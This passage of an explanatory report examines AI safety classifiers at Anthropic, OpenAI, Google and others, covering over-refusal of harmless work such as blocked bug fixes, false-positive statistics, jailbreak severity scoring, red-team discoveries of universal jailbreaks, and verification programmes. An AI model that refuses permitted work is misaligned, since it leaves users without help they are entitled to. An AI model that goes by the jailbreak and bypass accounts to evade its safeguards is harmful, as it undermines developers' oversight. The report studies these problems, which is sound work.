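People may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open problem. The rule prevents a developer from lowering a bad score after the calculation, but the developer could still score the axes too leniently, and a zero for capability gain ends the rating at once.

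### The scale applied to Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rules work together. Before the flaw became public, a jailbreak that led the model to find it would have provided a large gain, so the rating would have continued to the other axes. If the technique worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total might have understated the danger. The rater could then have raised the level, because the flaw was new, critical and present in software that many organisations use. Now that the flaw is public, the gain is zero and the rating stops at the first axis.

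Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0. All the models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, and several could find the vulnerabilities, so the gain from the jailbreak was zero and the other axes would not count.

An official who accepted the NSA's view would go further. If the technique could remove Fable 5's guardrails, the gain would be large, and the breadth might be too. The score for ease would lower the total somewhat, because the researchers needed several manual steps. The score for discoverability would probably have been low when Amazon first reported the technique privately, but it would have risen within days, because the press had described the technique by 16 June.

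The result depends almost entirely on capability gain, which is what the two sides disagreed about in June. With the scale, they could have seen where they disagreed and which test might resolve it. They would still have had to agree on who should run it and which other models to use for comparison.

### Who should do the rating

Anthropic currently rates the severity of jailbreaks of its own models. In June it was valued at $965 billion and was preparing to go public, so it had a lot to lose from a high score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that all developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for several developers. He and Rich Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports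 but dispute how severe the problems are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

They nevertheless support the CJS and want other companies to join, since a published scale at least lets outsiders check a rating. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert and, later, a separate organisation to receive reports, rate them and notify every affected developer. Computer security has had an organisation like this since 1988.

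After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic does not pay participants or require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks concerning biological and other weapons is much more secretive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this contrast is due more to outside pressure than to any difference in risk.

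The Resilient Cyber article compares a scale run by AI companies to one that software vendors might run for flaws in their own products. Its writer would prefer that an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic is also represented among the founding members, so the two efforts could still merge.

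The article also compares the CJS with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled it. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't account for whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected computer. The government has since replaced that approach with one that takes more account of circumstances. The CJS has a similar gap because none of its four axes measures what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous when the model can operate a company's live systems than when it answers customers' questions.

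No other developer appears to have publicly adopted the scale so far. Anthropic used the scale's terms on 1 September, when it reported in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That statement covers only the top level, so it would still be true if Anthropic had found a jailbreak it rated high (CJS-3).

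## Do other developers' filters show the same pattern?

OpenAI's cybersecurity filters went through much the same cycle as Anthropic's in 2026. They sent harmless programming work to a weaker model, users complained, OpenAI promised corrections, and five months later the filters began blocking far more than before. The evidence about Google's Gemini app is weaker because it comes almost entirely from users. China has instead set limits on both kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones.

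### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. In 2021 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children, and it told the game's developer, Latitude, to act. Latitude added a filter that April. Players soon complained that it also blocked innocent stories, and their best-known example mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". The filter had presumably treated the low age as a sign that the scene involved a child.

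Players were also angry to learn that Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged. A more accurate filter would have exposed fewer innocent stories, but it would not have resolved whether anyone should read players' private stories. Latitude later relaxed its moderation of private stories.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI checks biology requests in two stages. For GPT-5, a fast classifier first decided whether a message was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model placed it in one of three categories: weaponisation, high-risk dual use or low-risk dual use. The high-risk category covers substantial help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine. General scientific explanations are low-risk.

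This is a cascade like Anthropic's, but its rules were narrower than Fable 5's at launch. A school question about natural selection would go on to the second stage and should then pass.

OpenAI has published the detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct) for some of these monitors. The cybersecurity figures come from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026.

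| Monitor | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, first stage | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology, second stage | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cybersecurity, second stage, users' messages | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity, second stage, model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

A wrong flag in the second stage can block an answer. About three in four flags on the programming model's answers were wrong, meaning that OpenAI's experts had labelled the content as outside the company's restricted categories.

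OpenAI chose difficult examples to test the second stage, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the results are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. They also don't establish the false-positive rate, because precision depends on how many test examples were harmful. The monitor flagged about 46 percent of the harmless biology examples if half of the biology set was harmful, but only about 15 percent if a quarter was.

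The low precision was partly a choice. OpenAI wrote that it had favoured catching dangerous requests and that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product".

### Programmers sent to a weaker model

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. When a monitor detected suspicious activity, OpenAI could send the user's requests to the older GPT-5.2. At launch, OpenAI warned that this rerouting might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers.

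The checks applied to accounts, so programmers who were wrongly flagged could lose access to the better model, GPT-5.3-Codex, for unrelated work too. Affected users could regain it by joining a programme that verifies users, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for users of its programming tool Codex. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that companies using its models through the API can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity in their traffic passes a threshold.

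OpenAI did not tell every user about the switch at first. On 12 February a programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The programmer turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering (*Ask HN*, 2026). Some of that month's flags apparently came from a bug, which OpenAI fixed. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of "false triggers" and quoted the company's plan to add notices.

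OpenAI then added a notice to a test version of Codex, asked users to report mistaken switches, and said it would move to checking individual requests in most cases. It expected the switches to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. Four months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction it meant to keep invisible, and it also had to add a notice.

The same monitor also missed a lot of harmful content. OpenAI reports that red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six, or about one every 229 hours. In a second campaign, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI therefore had evidence for both loosening and tightening the system, and changing the threshold could not have fixed both problems.

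In March, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The safeguards could then also affect people who used ChatGPT for purposes other than cybersecurity.

### The tightening of July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the strongest version, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users and let them retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

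"Potentially harmful" covers a lot of dual-use work, so the tenfold increase could come from better detection, a broader definition or both. On another difficult test set, OpenAI reported detection rates of 94.8 percent for biology and 80.6 percent for cybersecurity. This time it did not publish precision, the share of flags that were correct.

New probes may reduce the damage from false alarms. They monitor Sol's internal activity while it writes an answer, and if they detect something suspicious, the system pauses the text while a separate check runs. If the check finds nothing harmful, the answer continues, so the user sees a short delay instead of a refusal.

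*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), an article about Codex on a personal blog, lists further complaints from system administrators, government contractors and security staff. One July report described the Codex app as "operationally unusable" for defensive work. Based only on collected complaints, the article argues that the classifier reacts to technical terms regardless of who owns the code.

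The article also describes an error in a different safeguard, a language model called Guardian that reviews the actions of OpenAI's programming agent. A change to Guardian's prompt on 9 July caused it to treat ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft. OpenAI restored the old prompt on 13 July. It could act quickly because it didn't have to retrain a classifier.

Katie Moussouris thinks American developers are under pressure to make their filters oversensitive. The timing of GPT-5.6 fits her view, since OpenAI released it nine days after the government lifted its order against Anthropic. But OpenAI gives a different reason, that its filters need to withstand attackers who adapt, and its outside red-teamers started work on 3 June, before Fable 5 came out.

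UK AISI's results would have justified stronger safeguards anyway. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks. Unlike real attackers, its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and exact rules. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones.

OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of a set of security tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6 percent without one. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced Sol's performance, whereas the disguises that Anthropic's researchers measured had made Claude's answers much worse. It succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks with the original safeguards and on none after OpenAI improved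 them.

### Stricter or more accurate?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. SecureBio used its BioTIER benchmark to check whether OpenAI's models and safeguards refuse harmful biology requests and answer harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
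| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's system stopped many more harmful requests than Sol's, but wrongful refusals rose almost fivefold, to 4.7 percent. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, Sol's system could have reached the same rate of wrongful refusals by lowering its threshold, and it would then have refused about 86 percent of the harmful requests. By this rough estimate, Astra's system was stricter but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The benchmark also counts the model's own evasive answers as refusals, so the classifiers may not be responsible for the whole change.

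OpenAI's tests of the chat models alone show a loosening followed by a smaller tightening. GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3 percent of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1 percent and Astra 2.2 percent. Across the three models, the share of dual-use requests handled safely went from 92.6 to 91.1 and then to 97.0 percent. Both measures improved from GPT-5.5 to Astra, so the training did more than make the models more or less strict.

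With Astra, OpenAI also began to vary the boundary by account. If OpenAI rates an account as high-risk, the model refuses most dual-use security requests that it would normally answer. Other users avoid these extra refusals, but a specialist whom OpenAI wrongly rates as high-risk will be blocked far more often.

### Distress and violence

In September 2025 OpenAI promised new guardrails for teenagers and people in emotional distress, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). That month it began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model, which it expected to respond more carefully. Many users complained that ChatGPT was replacing their chosen model even when they were in no danger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to single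 messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked.

OpenAI chose the substitute model for its better judgement, which was the reverse of the usual fallback. Users could still lose something they valued, such as the tone of a familiar model. OpenAI did not publish an error rate for the switches. In May 2026, it announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that ChatGPT would also look for signs of risk that emerge gradually.

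On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence, which it planned to start introducing within a few weeks. It had previously aimed to allow neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out some details. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises the new limits. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and restrict reconstructions of them, including how the attackers got their weapons. This applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent.

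When ChatGPT refuses a historian under these rules, the refusal is one OpenAI decided to accept, not a classifier's mistake. A chat model that helps someone reconstruct and compare massacres might feed a fixation even if every fact is public, so the objection that withholding public facts protects nobody is weaker here than in the case of Fable 5 and hay fever. OpenAI has not published evidence on how often such help feeds a fixation.

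A false positive can also have more serious effects than an interrupted answer. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The company plans to publish data in early 2027 on how it handles such cases.

### Google's Gemini app

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints about an update to the Gemini app from around 26 August 2026. Users reported that the app stopped stories mentioning blood or injury and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown (a simple text format) as a security risk. Some lost whole conversations. The app's average rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 in reviews after the update.

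These are all user reports on a blog about the downsides of AI. The only official statement the blog cites is a release note saying that the update contained the latest advances from Google's models. The note doesn't show that Google changed a filter, since a new chat model could also refuse more requests. The fall in ratings suggests that something annoyed many people, but reviewers may have had other complaints.

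The claim that the filters also miss explicit images is even weaker. It comes from one user's 26 tests, which the blog dates to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another. If the first date is right, the user posted the results before the update, so they can't show its effect. The second date is a day after the article was published.

Developers also complained that Google's AI Studio erased answers even when they had set its safety filters to block nothing. Google's documentation says that some protections, such as those for children, stay on at every setting, so an erased answer does not by itself show that Google overrode the developer's settings.

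In February 2024, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, Google admitted that the model had also become more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests. The company paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people while working on a fix.

### Freely available classifiers

Smaller companies often use classifiers that anyone can download. Meta reported in 2024 that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.0 percent of harmless English examples in its tests, down from 8.1 percent for Llama Guard 2. A company that applied such a classifier to all its traffic would get far more false alarms than Anthropic gets from its specialised weapons classifier, although Llama Guard covers many more subjects and the tests differ.

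Some free classifiers depend heavily on particular words. Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues tested classifiers that look for prompt injection, the hiding of instructions for a model in text it reads. Their test set, NotInject, contains 339 harmless texts with words that are common in such attacks. Leading classifiers' accuracy fell to around 60 percent on these texts, so they wrongly flagged roughly two in five. Keywords are a more plausible explanation for these classifiers' false alarms than for Fable 5's.

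OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes policies written for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that reads its rules each time it classifies a text. A company can correct a bad rule by rewriting it, without training a new classifier, but it still has to test the new wording, as the trouble with Guardian shows.

Researchers have also built benchmarks for wrongful refusals by chat models. XSTest, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 completely refused 38 percent of them. Meta then made fewer wrongful refusals a goal for Llama 3. OR-Bench, a larger benchmark presented in 2025, covers 32 models. Those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts generally refused a larger share of harmless ones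 too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

### China's limits on both errors

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It requires a service to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Both limits first appeared in a technical document in 2024. Compliance is formally voluntary, but regulators use these requirements when deciding whether to register a public chatbot.

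A developer cannot pass by refusing everything or by answering everything. If the classifier's scores for the two groups of questions form bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves must be at least 3.3 standard deviations apart for the developer to pass. A classifier that catches 95 percent of restricted questions but blocks 10 percent of unrestricted ones fails. Raising its threshold until it blocks only 5 percent of unrestricted questions would lower its detection rate to 90 percent, which is too low to pass. The developer has to build a better classifier or find easier test questions.

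The second option is a weakness because companies compile their own question banks, with at least 500 questions of each kind. Testers need to draw only 300 from each, so a service can wrongly refuse 15 harmless questions and still pass. A service that refuses 7 percent of such questions overall would pass about one time in ten by luck. The limit is also loose for everyday use, where refusing 5 percent of ordinary questions would be very irritating.

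The restricted topics include political ones, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and damaging the country's image. The questions a service should answer must also cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so developers cannot simply block politics. But a chatbot can repeat the official position on a sensitive question and count as having answered it, so the test of refusals does not measure candour. A low rate of wrongful refusals shows only that the service follows the government's division between permitted and forbidden questions.

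The table compares the main systems. The error rates come from different tests, so they do not rank the systems.

| System | Topics | What happens after a flag | Published error rates | Known corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology monitor | Weapons and high-risk dual-use biology | Blocks the answer | 64.7% precision (GPT-5, difficult examples); 4.7% of harmless requests refused (Astra, SecureBio) | Later versions added probes and a second check |
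| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor | Harmful and high-risk dual-use security work | Blocks the answer, switches models or restricts the account | 24.1% precision for answers (GPT-5.3-Codex, difficult examples) | Notices, plans for checks on single requests, an option to retry |
| ChatGPT's sensitive-chat routing | Emotional distress | Switches models | None | Explanation of the switch; attention to longer conversations |
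| Gemini app | Violence, sexual content and security, according to users | Refuses or cuts off the answer, according to users | None for the August update | None announced for the August update |
| Chinese public chatbots | Political and other content restricted by the state | Refuse to answer | Limit of 5% wrongful and at least 95% correct refusals | Developers must meet both limits |
| Llama Guard 3 | Many kinds of harmful content | Depends on the company using it | 4.0% of harmless examples flagged (Meta's test) | Down from 8.1% in the previous version |
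| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Sexual content involving children | Stopped the story; staff could read it | None | Looser moderation of private stories |

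## Does it help to check who is asking?

Checking who is asking helps the people who pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access programmes that give verified users a model with looser classifiers, so security professionals who join can do work that the public models block. There is little sign so far that the programmes have reduced false positives for anyone else, and some honest specialists cannot or will not join.

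### The same request from two people

Escape, a security company, gives the example of asking a model to find a faulty permission check in a program and prove that someone could exploit it. Both an attacker and a defender who wants to fix the flaw first would ask for this. If they send the same words, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, but a developer that knows who they are might.

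Verification changes π, the share of exchanges that are harmful, in the earlier formula for the share of blocks that are correct, dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)). It does not change the classifier's d or f.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a working exploit means harm, and a check admits 90 percent of those who mean no harm and 0.9 percent of those who do. About 1 in 100,000 of the people it admits then means harm. If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, as in the earlier example, the developer should block the request from the public and answer it for verified users.

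### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with two programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a Mythos model, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals looser classifiers on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access, all including Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

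| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
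| Main checks | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Also background checks and evidence of past work | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |

Applicants need a passport or other official photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A small firm without such proof needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

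Anthropic ties the looser settings to the work an applicant describes. It told one successful applicant in an e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described".

Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it fails), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Even permitted work sometimes triggers a block. The biology classifiers stay as they are. Members may use the programme only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients.

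By default, members must also accept data storage, including the 30-day rule for Mythos models, and let people review conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without filters. That overstates what members get, since some filters remain.

### Biologists and OpenAI's users

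Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. In September, it announced that it had enrolled the first members of a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government. Members get Mythos with biology safeguards meant for professional research and drug development, while the other safeguards stay in place. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The 30-day storage rule applies to them too.

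Much of what these researchers gain may come from the looser classifiers rather than the stronger model. On Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off. The gap was wider on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, where Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent.

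OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets programmers regain access to the better model if OpenAI's monitors have wrongly flagged them. It also controls access to specialised models. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber include Escape and the blogger George Liu, whose *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* calls Anthropic's programme similar.

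### What members have found

The published results come mostly from Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters story, gives a total of over 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. The second figure may include minor flaws, so serious discoveries may not have risen tenfold.

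These numbers show that the partners used the model for defense. They are weaker evidence that verifying users helps, because the partners also had a stronger model than everyone else and, in many cases, large security teams. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because finding flaws has become easy but people still have to confirm them.

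Anthropic's help page gives no enrolment figure for the Cyber Verification Program. The share of verified accounts that are misused would be more useful than a member count, because the whole argument depends on that share.

### An engineer and a one-line fix

In November 2026 a senior product engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude found an oversight that he could fix by changing one line, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. He described the episode in an angry post, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026).

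He knew he could apply for verification, but objected to waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data storage and handing over his passport, all with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked that the fix worked.

Some of his objections are weaker than he suggests. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gave seven business days as the limit for a decision, but the target for Defense Access has since fallen to two. Organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for Fable or Mythos can keep it. But he missed one obstacle. Only the owner or administrator of a company's account can apply on its behalf.

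More seriously, he shouldn't have needed verification. Anthropic says that people can use its public models to review code and patch known problems, so blocking a one-line repair was apparently an error under its own rules. A passport check lets one customer past the classifier without correcting that error.

His post also mentions work for which verification makes more sense. When somebody publishes an exploit for common software, he wants to know whether attackers could adapt it against his services. Finding out means trying an exploit, and Anthropic reserves help with this for verified users because the same help would serve someone attacking another company's services.

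Malware analysis falls between these cases. In May, a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to explain the installation script of a worm that looks for Claude Code's own files on infected computers. The request was blocked, and the writer was shown a link to the verification programme. In the summer, Anthropic published its four categories of cyber use and listed malware analysis as benign. But in October it was still advising people to apply to the programme if the classifiers interrupted this work.

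### Small firms and foreigners

Individuals can get only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester has to form a company to get the tier meant for penetration testing. A new company with one employee would still not meet the requirements for small firms unless it had an accreditation or a credited discovery. Anthropic has a reason to be stricter with people who work alone, since nobody supervises their use of a model that writes exploits, but many honest testers work this way.

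Anthropic also considers the laws where an applicant operates, the risk that someone will pass on the model's abilities, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to give access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. In September, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

Some foreign organizations can still get access. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access. These are large institutions with close ties to Washington or its allies, and a small security firm in Nairobi may find it harder to satisfy the same reviewers. Compelled access is a real danger, since a government could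 force even an honest firm to cooperate, but rules that address it will exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

### Passports and stolen accounts

Blockport reports that a company called Persona checks the identity documents and that Anthropic promises not to train models on them. Neither measure rules out the leak that the engineer fears. The extra exposure is small for a company that already verifies its staff, but an independent researcher who works under a pseudonym may lose much more.

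A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Under the earlier assumptions, the developer should answer a request only if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 10,000. If attackers took over one in every 10,000 verified accounts and used them as often as their owners had, the risk would go back to that limit.

Anthropic therefore requires members of Defense Access to protect their accounts. They must already give a second proof of identity at login and use access keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will have to use a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer be allowed to use such keys. Organisations in the higher tiers must also use devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic.

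These rules make theft harder, but organisations vouch for many of their own precautions. On a Team plan, approval covers every user, including employees who do no security work. The rules are also less effective against an approved employee who misuses the model, which is one reason Anthropic wants to keep the conversations.

### Who decides who is legitimate

The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* argues that verification lets AI companies decide who can use the best security tools. Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known researcher at IBM, complained that Fable blocked her even when she wanted it to read a blog post. Few people in her field would doubt that she is a legitimate user, but she would still need Anthropic's approval.

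A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic again makes the decision. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm therefore faces a commercial risk, because a competitor may be able to offer clients work done with Mythos while the firm waits for approval.

Anthropic already decides what its classifiers block, and without verification it would have to apply one rule to everybody. Most penetration testers would probably prefer an imperfect application process to a rule that blocks them all. This is a good argument for having a verification programme, but not for leaving appeals to the company that runs it. Government involvement is only a partial remedy. It adds a second reviewer for the top tier, but the government's own dispute with Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline in June.

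### Attackers who do not apply

Criminals can use open-weight models without anyone's permission. The engineer points out that people have altered some of these models to stop them refusing requests. Mark Lambert, an executive at the security company ArmorCode, makes a related point in SecurityBrief US: "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". He was explaining why verified access is useful, and ArmorCode is a member of Anthropic's programme.

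The objection is strong where an open-weight model can do the task. GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw and helped the engineer fix it, so blocking Claude protected nobody and delayed him. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws in the code from Amazon's report.

The objection that attackers can switch to an open-weight model is much weaker for tasks that only the best models can do. An attacker who switches then gets less help than a verified defender, who can use the stronger model. This advantage lasts until open-weight models catch up, so defenders have a limited time to find and repair flaws first. Glasswing makes sense as an attempt to use that time. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should stop requiring verification for a task once a freely available model does it about as well.

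In the meantime, much of the burden falls on defenders who don't qualify for vetted access. They have the same open-weight models as the attackers, plus whatever help they can get from the public version of Claude.

### People outside the programmes

Unverified users still get Fable's usual fallback to an Opus model, but Opus has its own classifiers. The engineer complained that the older model also tried to stop him.

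For most users, the safeguards reduce performance only slightly. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, although a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The average is also a poor guide to the effect on a toxicologist, whose questions may nearly all go to the weaker model.

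Anthropic attributed the reductions in false positives that it announced in August and September to new rules and more precise classifiers, not to verification. The August improvement, in biology, came before the company had opened its biology programme to most scientists. When Anthropic announced the September improvement, in cybersecurity, the Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos.

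Verification may have affected the November figures, because by then security professionals could move from Fable to Mythos. If they accounted for 40 percent of Fable's blocks and half of them moved, blocks would fall by 20 percent even if the classifier stayed the same and the remaining users were blocked as often as before.

Their departure could even make things worse for the specialists who remain. In the example at the start of this section, the check admits 90 percent of honest people and almost no attackers, so the share of attackers among those not admitted rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. A developer would then have more reason to block requests for exploits from that group. Ordinary programmers need a different improvement, a classifier that can tell a bug fix from an attack. Anthropic said in October that it was still working on that.

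## Are classifiers gaining on the people who try to get past them?

Classifiers on the best-defended models are gaining on people who copy known techniques, but not clearly on specialists, who still find new ways through within hours or days. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said its experts needed ten minutes to break one model's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. But by then the institute had broken every system it had tested. It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from better classifiers and how much from blocking more harmless requests.

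### The trade-off curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a classifier's detection rate on the vertical axis and its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for each threshold a developer could choose. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along the curve, while improving the classifier raises the whole curve. Attackers who find a good way to disguise their requests lower it again.

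The table gives three points on each of three such curves. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart. The disguise reduces this distance to three, and the better classifier increases it to five.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Caught after attackers find a disguise | Caught by a better classifier, without the disguise |
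|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 46% | 97% |
| 1% | 95% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 99% | 91% | over 99.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the disguise cuts detection from 95 to 75 percent. Lowering the threshold can bring detection back to 95 percent, but the classifier will then block about 9 percent of harmless requests. If the developer instead builds the much better classifier, it will detect 95 percent against the disguise while blocking 1 percent of harmless requests, which are the same rates the old classifier had before attackers used the disguise.

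Developers are gaining if attackers have to work harder each year to get the same help while the false-positive rate stays the same or falls. Few tests measure both attacker effort and false positives. Anthropic's first prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack, but it refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI tested this on difficult requests from real users and red-teamers. The result did not hold in SecureBio's biology test, where Astra's system refused more harmful requests than Sol's but also nearly five times as many harmless ones.

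### A game with costs on both sides

Researchers were studying this kind of contest long before chat models existed. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game. The filter's owner loses something for each spam message that gets through and more for each legitimate message that the filter blocks. The spammer gains from each message delivered but pays for every change needed to disguise it. The spammer will therefore turn a message x into a disguised version x′ only if

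W(x, x′) < U(delivered) − U(blocked),

where W is the cost of the changes and U is what each outcome is worth to the spammer. A filter can thus stop spam without being impossible to beat, as long as beating it costs more than a delivered message is worth.

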